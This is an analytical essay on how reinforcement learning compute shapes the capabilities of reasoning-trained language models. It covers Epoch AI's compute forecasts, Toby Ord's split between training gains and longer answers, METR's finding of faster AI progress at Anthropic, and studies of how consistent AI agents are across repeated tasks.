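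A developer with a small fixed budget should put almost all of it into pretraining, because reinforcement learning achieves little when it starts from a weak model. As the budget grows, the best share for reinforcement learning rises. For the 20-million-parameter model, it rose from 5% to 32%. A formula fitted to all the researchers' runs put the best share at about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter model, each at the smallest budget at which that size was the best choice.

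Spending on reinforcement learning grows faster than the total training budget when its share of that budget rises. If the budget grows a hundredfold while the share goes from 5% to 32%, spending on reinforcement learning grows 640-fold and spending on pretraining about 72-fold. The extra growth is temporary because the share cannot exceed 100%.

These results are for pass@1. On pass@16, the 20-million-parameter model improved sharply at first and then slowly, while the larger models hardly improved and sometimes got slightly worse. Further pretraining often improved pass@16 more than reinforcement learning with the same compute. An analysis of individual moves found that, on hard puzzles, training strengthened the model's preference for some bad moves as well as bringing out good ones, which may explain the pass@16 results. The models learned to consider more alternatives but not to look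 further ahead, and they still failed on lines of more than five moves.

Chess models trained on move records are very different from commercial language models. The study used at most around 10²⁰ operations for reinforcement learning, several thousand times less than Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek's R1. Shen and colleagues also checked the pattern on language. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, saved 14 versions during pretraining, and trained each with reinforcement learning on about 25,000 mathematics problems. Lower pretraining loss was again associated with a higher final pass@1, and longer pretraining with faster improvement. Because the check used only one model, it supports the general pattern but not the exact percentages.

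### Running into the limit on total compute

In May 2025, Epoch AI argued that gains in reasoning-trained models had come from devoting a rising share of training compute to reinforcement learning. OpenAI had released o3 four months after o1 and had used ten times as much training compute, a figure that almost certainly referred to reinforcement learning. Increases that large are possible only while reinforcement learning is a small part of total training compute. Once it becomes a large part, it can grow only as fast as the total, which was then growing about fourfold a year.

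How soon that would happen depended on the starting point, and few developers had disclosed theirs. These are the figures that Epoch AI collected or estimated, with one that Khatri and colleagues give for R1-Zero:

| Model | RL compute as a share of its base model's pretraining |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Phi-4-reasoning | under 0.01% |
| Nvidia Llama-Nemotron Ultra | under 1% |
| DeepSeek R1-Zero | 3.75% |
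| DeepSeek R1 | about 20% |

The Microsoft and Nvidia models were first trained to imitate the reasoning of stronger models, which probably greatly reduced the reinforcement learning they needed. R1 is a better guide to what it cost to reach the frontier. Epoch AI estimated that R1's reinforcement learning cost about $1 million. That looks high next to the 100,000 GPU-hours that Khatri and colleagues give for R1-Zero, which would cost $200,000 at Epoch AI's price of $2 per GPU-hour.

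The forecast hardly depends on which estimate is right. The largest training runs used about 10²⁶ operations and were growing fourfold a year. If reinforcement learning started at 6 × 10²³ operations, Epoch AI's estimate for R1, and grew tenfold every four months, or a thousandfold a year, the initial gap of about 170 times would shrink by a factor of 250 a year and close in about 11 months. Starting from a fifth as much compute would add only three or four months.

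Epoch AI concluded that growth in reasoning compute would slow within about a year, and that progress in reasoning models might slow with it. It saw further obstacles in a shortage of suitable problems and the cost of the experiments needed to find good training methods. It added that if better data and algorithms had produced most of the progress, improvement could stay fast after compute growth slowed.

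As far as outsiders can tell, the forecast was right that the tenfold jumps in reinforcement learning compute would end. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some far fewer. If reinforcement learning compute had kept growing tenfold every four months from R1's level, it alone would have passed 10²⁶ operations before the end of 2025. So for most Claude models, the jumps must have ended or started from a much lower base. But capability gains did not slow as the forecast expected.

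The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different objection in 2025, that a model learns little from each unit of compute in reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on its prediction of every token. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it may write thousands of tokens and then receive a single right-or-wrong reward, which carries at most one bit of information. R1-Zero's training run had 10,400 steps of 512 answers, which produced about 5.3 million rewards, or less than a megabyte of information. Its base model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The information per unit of compute falls further as tasks get longer, since a model that works for hours may still receive only one reward.

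The arithmetic is right, but a bit about whether a model's own reasoning succeeded is evidently worth far more than a bit about the next word on a web page. Kaplan's post gives pretraining loss alongside scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one number. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports these values for OpenAI's models:

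| Model | Type | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | non-reasoning | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | non-reasoning | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | reasoning-trained | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | reasoning-trained | 0.902 | 149 |

Better pretraining raised GPT-4.5's score 10 points above GPT-4o's, while o1 gained 15.5 points with practically no improvement in pretraining loss. Scores also rose from 130 to 133 to 140 across three Claude models with almost identical pretraining loss. The highest score was from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the only one of the three with a thinking mode. Reinforcement learning compute can't account for all of these differences, because they also reflect every other change made after pretraining and the extra tokens that reasoning-trained models use to answer.

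Ord's objection holds up better as a claim about how much compute further gains require. The step from o1 to o3 took about ten times the compute and added 6.5 points, well under half the gap between GPT-4o and o1. If the log-linear law applied to this index, gaining another 6.5 points would take another tenfold increase in compute.

In early 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth in the length of tasks AI models could complete would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable fraction of compute spending. That length had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The forecast has a year left, so it is too early to call it wrong, but by autumn 2026 there was no sign of a slowdown at the one company that had let outside investigators study its internal data on the question.

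### Faster progress at Anthropic

The investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and publishes the task-length measurements. They spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with internal data on compute and AI use. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, came out on 5 November 2026.

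The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors). METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement was AECI, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

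METR attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, although other causes had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months.

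If this is right, it is a serious problem for the view that progress must slow once reinforcement learning can no longer take a larger share of compute. METR found that compute had not started to grow faster, so something else must explain the change in the pace of progress. It did not find that compute had stopped growing or stopped mattering.

The estimate of that change depends on the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative methods, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models might be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. At 1.1, there would be little acceleration to explain, but still no slowdown.

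Staff estimates of their own productivity are a poor substitute for such measurements. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. If all of a company's researchers became 12 times as productive, its pace might be expected to more than double. Either the estimates are inflated, or the research depends on steps that more productive researchers cannot shorten, such as waiting for experiments to finish.

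The judgment about bottlenecks deserves the most caution. METR was not confident in it and had changed its view of the various bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Accepting the finding therefore depends largely on trusting METR, which took no payment from Anthropic. The finding also covers only one developer, which was gaining ground on its rivals at the time.

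### What counts as investment

Kaplan's post credits most of the recent growth in capability to algorithmic progress, meaning any improvement in method that lets a developer reach the same result with less compute. The precision fix that raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 is a small example. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish said the same day that much of the recent gain had come from better algorithms and not only from more compute. McCandlish added that capability could grow faster as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs do not get much bigger.

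Anthropic has reasons to present itself as an efficient user of compute, but outside estimates also attribute much of the progress to algorithms. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Combined with Epoch AI's earlier estimate that compute grows fourfold a year, this would make training runs 24 times as effective each year, with algorithms contributing about 56% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed falls 16- to 60-fold a year. That estimate is for matching a capability another developer has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first because a latecomer can learn from the leader's methods and outputs.

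Compute and algorithms are less separate than such sums imply, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modelled this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assumed that spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress and ruled out a runaway acceleration from software alone. Given that compute and task length had both grown at constant rates since 2019, the model implies that growth in task length is proportional to growth in compute, so a slowdown in compute would slow both algorithmic progress and growth in task length.

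METR's finding is hard to reconcile with a strict version of that model, because capability growth at Anthropic sped up while compute growth did not. AI labour could explain the difference. If AI systems do part of the research, a developer can increase its research effort without hiring people or doing larger training runs. This still takes compute, but for running models instead of training them.

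The revenue that helps fund training was still growing quickly in 2026. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was on course to grow eightfold in 2026. Growth accelerated partly because Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year compared with OpenAI's three- to fourfold, made up an increasing share of the total. Todd considered it crucial whether Anthropic could continue to grow at that pace.

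Developers largely keep private how much of their training spending goes to reinforcement learning. Most of the public figures come from developers of open models and date from 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that safety work took 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, but this newer figure does not show reinforcement learning's share. METR saw separate Anthropic data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, but the public has only the redacted report. Nobody outside the laboratories can currently plot a leading model's capability against its reinforcement learning compute, as Khatri and colleagues did for their own models.

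Training investment in the broad sense has continued to grow and to improve models through 2026, without the slowdown that several forecasters expected. The evidence that adding reinforcement learning compute in particular continues to help comes from much smaller models, where each further gain takes several times more compute than the last. Better reinforcement learning methods help reasoning-trained models first. But better pretraining methods, or an AI system that speeds up research in general, can improve both reasoning-trained and non-reasoning models, so faster progress overall does not by itself widen the gap between them.

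## How much more capable reasoning-trained models are

The gap between reasoning-trained and non-reasoning models was large from the start. In September 2024, o1-preview, OpenAI's early release of o1, scored 43 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on AIME 2024 and 22 points higher on GPQA Diamond. On problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, o1-preview reached the 62nd percentile of human competitors and GPT-4o reached the 11th, according to *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*.

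Those two models may have differed in more than reasoning training, so comparing the same model with thinking mode on and off is more informative.

### One model with thinking on and off

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives scores for V4-Pro, the larger of two models, with thinking off and at two levels of effort (all figures in %):

| Benchmark | Task | Off | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apex Shortlist | hard competition mathematics | 9.2 | 85.5 | 90.2 |
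| HMMT, February 2026 | competition mathematics | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming problems | 56.8 | 89.8 | 93.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions in many fields | 7.7 | 34.5 | 37.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 72.9 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | recall of facts | 45.0 | 46.2 | 57.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | broad multiple-choice exam | 82.9 | 87.1 | 87.5 |
| SWE Verified | fixing real software | 73.6 | 79.4 | 80.6 |
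| Toolathlon | multi-step work with software tools | 46.3 | 49.0 | 51.8 |
| SWE Pro | harder software tasks | 52.1 | 54.4 | 55.4 |

The gap is widest where the model has to get a long derivation right in a single answer. In the last three rows, the model works as an agent, running commands and using the results to choose what to do next. In the coding tests it can do this for up to 500 steps. A chain of thought probably adds so little in these three rows because the model can try something and check whether it worked even with thinking off.

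The mathematics scores probably exaggerate the gap. On the reasoning and knowledge tests, DeepSeek allowed a context window (the limit on prompt and answer together) of about 8,000 tokens with thinking off and 384,000 at Max. It had also trained separate specialist models for each setting, with different penalties on long answers, and then trained one model to imitate them all. The model with thinking off is therefore a reasoning-trained model that has learned to answer briefly. Its score doesn't simply measure the strength of the underlying model, since V4-Pro does worse on HMMT than the smaller V4-Flash with thinking off, 31.7% to 40.8%, but slightly better with thinking on.

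The benefit of reasoning depends on the difficulty of a problem as well as its type. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares low and high effort in GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, on 160 problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts. Overall accuracy hardly differed, at 82.5% with low effort and 86.3% with high effort. High effort raised accuracy from 53.8% to 69.2% on the third of the problems that people found hardest, but made no significant difference on the easiest third. The hardest third contained only 52 problems, so the gain was eight more correct answers.

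Broader tests also show a wide gap. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*, published by a firm that benchmarks AI models, gives these results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on an index of ten tests, several of them agentic:

| Setting | Index score | Output tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 28 | not given | not given |
| Low | 33 | 4,000 | $0.26 |
| Medium | 39 | 8,000 | $0.50 |
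| High | 42 | 13,000 | $0.81 |
| Extra high | 44 | 20,000 | $1.18 |
| Max | 47 | 29,000 | $1.99 |

From low to max, each doubling of output adds about 5 points. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a similarly steady rise in accuracy and output length in a later model. The step from off to low is no larger than the step from low to medium, so most of the 19-point gap comes from thinking longer rather than from thinking at all. The comparison again gives the thinking settings a higher output limit. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* limits non-reasoning models to 16,384 tokens but lets reasoning models write as many as their developers allow.

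Results on professional work are mixed. In GDPval-AA, judges compare pairs of finished documents from tasks in 44 occupations, and the outcomes determine Elo ratings like those in chess. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis rated Claude Opus 4.7 at 1753 with thinking on and 1677 with it off. By the usual Elo formula, the thinking version would win about 61% of comparisons with the other. In April, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B was rated at 1416 with thinking and 1392 without, which implies a win rate of 53%. But GPT-5.6 Sol gained 19 to 22 points from thinking at max effort on each of the four industry indexes, such as finance and law, that had scores for both settings. The narrow gap on GDPval-AA may therefore reflect that test, or those models, more than office work in general.

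In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) gave its highest score for a non-reasoning model to Claude Opus 4.5, a reasoning-trained model with its thinking mode switched off. It scored 60, ahead of Alibaba's Qwen3 Max at 55. With thinking on, it scored 70, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*. If reasoning training contributed to the score of 60, the 10-point gap understates the benefit of that training.

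Comparing frontier models with and without reasoning is becoming impossible. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has no setting that turns reasoning off (Willison, 2026, *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting*), so outsiders can only compare its effort levels. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores on a newer version of the index, from 43 at low effort to 57 at max.

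### The gain as a multiple of training compute

Percentage-point gains are hard to compare across tests, since a rise from 40% to 60% on one may be easier than a rise from 85% to 90% on another. In 2025, Epoch AI converted the gains of the first reasoning-trained models into a common unit, the "compute-equivalent gain", which is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase a non-reasoning model's pretraining compute for it to match its reasoning-trained counterpart.

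The calculation starts with a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, whose training compute and benchmark scores are roughly known. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve f that gives the expected score for each amount of pretraining compute. It then read the curve backwards, from the reasoning-trained model's score to the compute that would produce it:

gain = f⁻¹(score of the reasoning-trained model) ÷ (training compute of the non-reasoning model)

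Suppose the curve gives a score of 50% at 10²⁵ training operations and 70% at 10²⁶. If a non-reasoning model trained with 10²⁵ operations scores 50% and its reasoning-trained counterpart scores 70%, the gain is equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute.

Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much training compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. It repeated the exercise on two mathematics benchmarks, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, with o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other versions of o1. The estimated multiples ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning-trained models had most likely used less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts, so the gain was much larger than the extra compute. Epoch AI thought reasoning training was plausibly a bigger advance than the transformer, the network design behind modern language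 models, at least on these benchmarks.

The range from 1 to 100 is very wide and depends on several assumptions. Epoch AI partly guessed which models to pair. It treated Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training, and it assumed that o3 came from GPT-4o, though it may have come from GPT-4.1. Epoch AI also had few models to fit each curve to, and some may have been trained on the test questions.

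The curve also includes improvements that came from better pretraining methods rather than more compute. This makes compute look more productive than it is and the gain from reasoning look too small. An S-curve is nearly flat at the top, so when a model scores close to the maximum, a small error in its score causes a large error in the equivalent compute.

One multiple is also unlikely to hold for every kind of task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget, the gain on OTIS Mock AIME was four times the gain on GPQA Diamond. When Epoch AI compared pairs of models across all the benchmarks in its database, about 10% showed practically no improvement, while most of the others showed more than 5 percentage points. Benchmarks for creative writing and for guessing where a photograph was taken were among those where scores hardly improved. Epoch AI warned that benchmarks tend to have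 answers that are easy to check, so they overrepresent the tasks that suit reasoning training.

The tenfold figure combines the effects of training and longer answers. To separate them, Epoch AI compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both with thinking off and with thinking on. It attributed the improvement with thinking off to training, and the further improvement with thinking on to longer answers. The two effects were about equal, so each accounts for a factor of about 3.2 in the tenfold gain (3.2 × 3.2 ≈ 10). But even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the gain that Epoch AI attributed to training came from longer answers.

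### Training or longer answers

In October 2025 Toby Ord used the same data to correct for this. Ord plotted the score of each version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet against the average number of tokens it wrote, with tokens on a logarithmic scale. The points lay close to a straight line, so each doubling of length added about the same number of percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the presumed base, fell slightly below the line.

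The vertical distance from that point up to the line is the gain from training at equal length, because it compares the two models at the same number of tokens. The rest of the gain comes from moving along the line to longer answers. Ord's results, in percentage points, were:

| Benchmark | Gain from training at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
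| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH Level 5, the longest answers were about 30 times as long as the base model's.

The figures depend on extending the line a little, since no version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote answers as short as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. They also assume the line is straight, which it cannot be near 0% or 100%. Ord reports that with S-shaped curves, the training gain is still by far the smaller of the two gains. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet also benefited from other improvements, the part due to reasoning training would be even smaller. The data don't show whether the gains in other companies' models, or in later ones, divide the same way.

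One could reply to Ord that the model could make use of 30 times as many tokens only because reinforcement learning had taught it to. Ord accepts in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that training unlocked the productive use of longer chains of thought. The disagreement is then about how much of the gain to credit to reinforcement learning and how much to the extra tokens. The gain needs both, and the MATH Level 5 figures show why there is no single way to divide it.

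Training alone raises the base model's score by 6 points, and training with longer answers raises it by 34. Ord's split adds training first and length second, so it credits training with 6 points and length with the other 28. His method has no figure for how much the base model would gain by writing 30 times as much without the training. Whatever that gain is, training accounts for the rest of the 34 points when answers are long. If the gain is zero, length helps only the trained model, and adding length first would credit training with all 34 points.

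Much therefore depends on u, which the evidence suggests is small unless something can check the answers. Prompting for a chain of thought helped DeepSeek's V3 only a little, and taking the most common of 16 answers barely helped GPT-4o. With a checker, u appears much larger, since the base models that Yue and colleagues tested solved far more problems within hundreds of attempts than on the first. A model without reasoning training can use extra tokens to produce correct answers, but it has trouble telling which ones are correct.

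The reply is therefore right about what caused the gain, because without the training most of the extra tokens would have been wasted. Ord's figures still measure how much of the gain a user has to keep paying for.

### Paying once or at every use

A developer pays once for a gain from training and can spread that cost over every later use of the model, but pays for a gain from longer answers each time. Ord estimates that the first reasoning-trained models cost only about 1% more to train than their base models. But if their best results take 30 times as many tokens, each of those results costs about 30 times as much to produce. The leading developers already spend more on running models than on training them.

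The source of progress affects how to interpret a forecast of capability. If progress comes mainly from training, performance that is expensive this year may soon be available at an ordinary price. If it comes mainly from longer answers, the highest scores show what a model can do for users willing to pay for the extra length, and everyday users get much less capability.

Ord estimates from OpenAI's published charts that ten times as much reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as letting it write three times as many tokens. This was an excellent trade while reinforcement learning used little compute. A tenfold increase from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute would raise total training compute by about 9%, and the model could then reach the same score with a third of the tokens each time it is used. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold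 increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord concluded in November 2025 that most further gains from this kind of training would have to come from longer answers.

The best-documented step since then, by contrast, raised scores without using more tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra at max effort scored 53 on the index, 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra generated 27,000 tokens per task, slightly fewer than the older model's 29,000. On a separate index for coding agents, Astra scored 7 points higher with a third of the tokens. On Ord's chart, nearly all of this improvement would count as a gain at equal length.

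The gain may not have come from reinforcement learning, since Astra may also have had better pretraining or be a larger model. OpenAI also charged two and a half times as much per token for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra's cost per task at max effort was about 60% higher. If the price reflects the cost of running the model, part of the gain still depends on spending more each time the model is used, on more expensive tokens rather than on more tokens. Ord's method counts only tokens, so it does not account for this.

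Longer thinking is still expensive within a single model. Astra cost $0.82 per task at low effort and $3.26 at max. The gains also became smaller at higher effort. On the newer version of the index, going from low to medium effort added 9 points while using less than twice as many tokens, whereas going from medium to max tripled the tokens and added 5 points, raising the score from 52 to 57.

A reasoning model at low effort can cost less to run than a similarly capable model with thinking off. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 at low effort roughly matched Claude Opus 4.7 with thinking off, and that running the whole index cost about $500 with GPT-5.5 and about $1,000 with Opus 4.7.

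### Did reasoning-trained models speed up progress?

A one-off gain and a faster rate of improvement are different things, and "pulling ahead" requires the second. For Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), researchers looked for a change of pace in four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, the original of Anthropic's AECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several sets of mathematics problems
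- an index built from WeirdML V2, in which a model has five attempts to submit working machine learning code and no outside tools

They fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was one straight line, which represents a constant rate of progress. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The others bent upwards, and the most extreme was a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

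A more flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better, so the researchers judged the curves by their predictions. They fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, measured its prediction errors on later results, then moved the date forward by one observation and repeated the process. The main criterion was the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) over the following six months. To check how robust the ranking was, they left out parts of the data in turn and kept any curve that beat the winner at least 5% of the time. Epoch AI calls this last step an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

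On the first three measures, progress had clearly accelerated compared with a single line fitted to data from 2023 onward. The two-line model predicted best across the three, with reasoning models starting from a higher level and then improving two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best, with no sign of acceleration. These conclusions held under four ways of choosing which models to include.

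The acceleration coincides with the arrival of reasoning-trained models, but the curves alone cannot show that these models caused it. Several upward-bending curves that ignore the distinction between reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted almost as well on individual measures. In those months, developers were also using more reinforcement learning, using more compute to answer questions, and having models write out their reasoning, all at the same time. Once reasoning models held most of the records, dividing models by type was nearly the same as dividing them by date.

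V4-Pro's mathematics scores more than double when thinking is turned on, with no change in the underlying model, so reasoning can account for at least some of the jump in level. Comparisons with thinking on and off do not explain the faster rate of improvement. Developers could have produced that faster rate by increasing their spending on reinforcement learning from a very low base, in which case it might not last. Better pretraining or AI help with research could also have contributed.

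WeirdML V2 showed no clear acceleration, which Epoch AI suggests is because developers had not trained their models for such restricted conditions. That would be consistent with reinforcement learning having caused the acceleration on other measures, but only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, too little to detect a change of pace with any confidence. The three measures that did accelerate draw mainly on mathematics and programming, and Epoch AI cautions that other work may not have sped up in the same way.

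## Whether reasoning-trained models are more consistent

A model's average score can rise with little gain in consistency. Suppose a model always solves five of ten tasks and never solves the other five. After more training, it still always solves the first five and now solves each of the others on half its attempts. Its average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) has risen from 50% to 75%, but its average chance of solving a task five times in a row (pass^5) has risen only from 50% to 51.6%.

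There is some reason to expect reinforcement learning to improve consistency more than this, because it concentrates a model's probability on answers that passed a check. Researchers have looked for the improvement by giving models the same task several times and by rewording it.

### Repeating agent tasks

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents. The models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, range from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers used two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA's 165 tasks involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In the airline tasks, the agent deals with simulated customers who want to book, change or cancel flights. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because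 earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers then repeated the tests under altered conditions. They had GPT-4o reword each instruction in five ways, gave every tool call a 20% chance of a fault such as a timeout, and changed the format of the tools' data, for example by renaming fields or writing dates differently. After each task, the model rated its own confidence from 0 to 100.

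The overall reliability score averages consistency over repeated runs, robustness to the altered conditions, and predictability, which depends on how closely the model's stated confidence matches its results. The researchers scored safety violations separately so that averaging would not hide rare but serious harm.

Over the two years, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than non-reasoning ones, but their reliability had improved less than their accuracy. Their advantage in consistency alone was weaker, and it was not significant on τ-bench. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways of solving a task.

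Part of the lag behind accuracy comes from how the score is calculated. Robustness is accuracy under altered conditions divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. Most models were already close to 1 for tool faults and changed formats, which together make up two-ninths of the overall score. Those two components had almost no room to rise, so the overall score would have lagged behind accuracy even if the other components had kept pace. The exception was rewording, which most frontier models handled well on τ-bench but several handled much worse on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the instructions can lead an agent to run a different web search.

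The consistency part also combines three equally weighted measures: whether the outcomes agree, whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order, and whether its resource use is steady. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order, and on GAIA their use of tokens and computing varied widely. A model that thinks at length on one run and briefly on the next scores lower even if it is right both times. If resource use typically varies by half its average, the resource score is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. This variation matters to someone planning a budget but not to a customer waiting for a refund, who cares only about the outcome.

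The τ-bench result also comes from only 26 tasks. The outcome of one task can move a model's average by almost 4 percentage points, so a real advantage for reasoning models could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

### How a better model can look less consistent

Outcome consistency is the component closest to the claim about reasoning-trained models. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues take the share of runs that succeeded, p, and calculate

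outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

They then average the result over all tasks. The conference version of the paper corrects a mistake in how an earlier draft stated this calculation. The formula comes from the variance of a success-or-failure result, p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². This is also twice the probability that two runs of the task agree, minus 1.

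Failure counts as much as success here, because an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent:

| Success rate p | Outcome consistency | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.00001 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 |

When a model's success rate on a hard task rises from 0.1 to 0.5, its outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to 0. Consistency returns to 0.64 only when the success rate reaches 0.9. In the opening example, the model's consistency falls from 1.0 to 0.5 because it learns to solve five more tasks, but only half the time.

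This could explain why small models did so well. A small model that fails most of GAIA's harder tasks on every run gets a high consistency score on them, while a larger model that solves some of them on some runs but not others gets a low one. The results by difficulty partly fit this explanation. Some models were more consistent on harder tasks, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to low accuracy, since a model that rarely succeeds fails consistently. Others were less consistent on harder tasks, as one would expect of models that nearly always solve the easy ones.

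The smaller model may still be preferable where failures have serious consequences, because when an agent always fails on the same known tasks, its owner can send those tasks to a person.

Under this formula, a model with high enough accuracy must also score high on outcome consistency. If its average accuracy is a, its consistency is at least (2a − 1)², however its successes are distributed over tasks. This minimum is 0.81 at 95% accuracy and zero at 50%, where any score is possible. The dip therefore matters most on benchmarks where models' accuracy is still in the middle of the range.

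Using only five runs causes a smaller distortion. A task with a true success rate of exactly 0.5 should score zero, but five runs can't split evenly, and the expected score is 0.20. This raises the scores of the least consistent models the most, so the differences between models look smaller than they are.

Pass^5 has no such dip, since it rises whenever the success rate does, and the researchers' concern still holds by that measure. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, a dashboard for the same experiments, reports a substantial gap for every model between solving a task at least once and solving it every time. The models are therefore inconsistent, but the finding that small models match large ones in consistency is weaker evidence against the claim than it first appears.

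### An uneven comparison

The two types of model also ran at different settings for temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the choice of each token. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero wherever they could, so that the software always took the most probable token. In those runs, the remaining variation came from sources such as small rounding differences that depend on server load. Reasoning models do not let users set the temperature, so they ran at their developers' defaults, which usually involve random sampling.

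This probably put the reasoning models at a disadvantage, but they were still generally more reliable, and their lead might have been larger at equal settings. The disadvantage partly reflects real use, because customers cannot change the reasoning models' setting either. Many users also run non-reasoning models at a temperature above zero, and the researchers acknowledge that such models may then be less reliable than their results indicate.

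However, the oldest models in the sample, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, are all non-reasoning, so some of the advantage of reasoning models may come from two years of other improvements.

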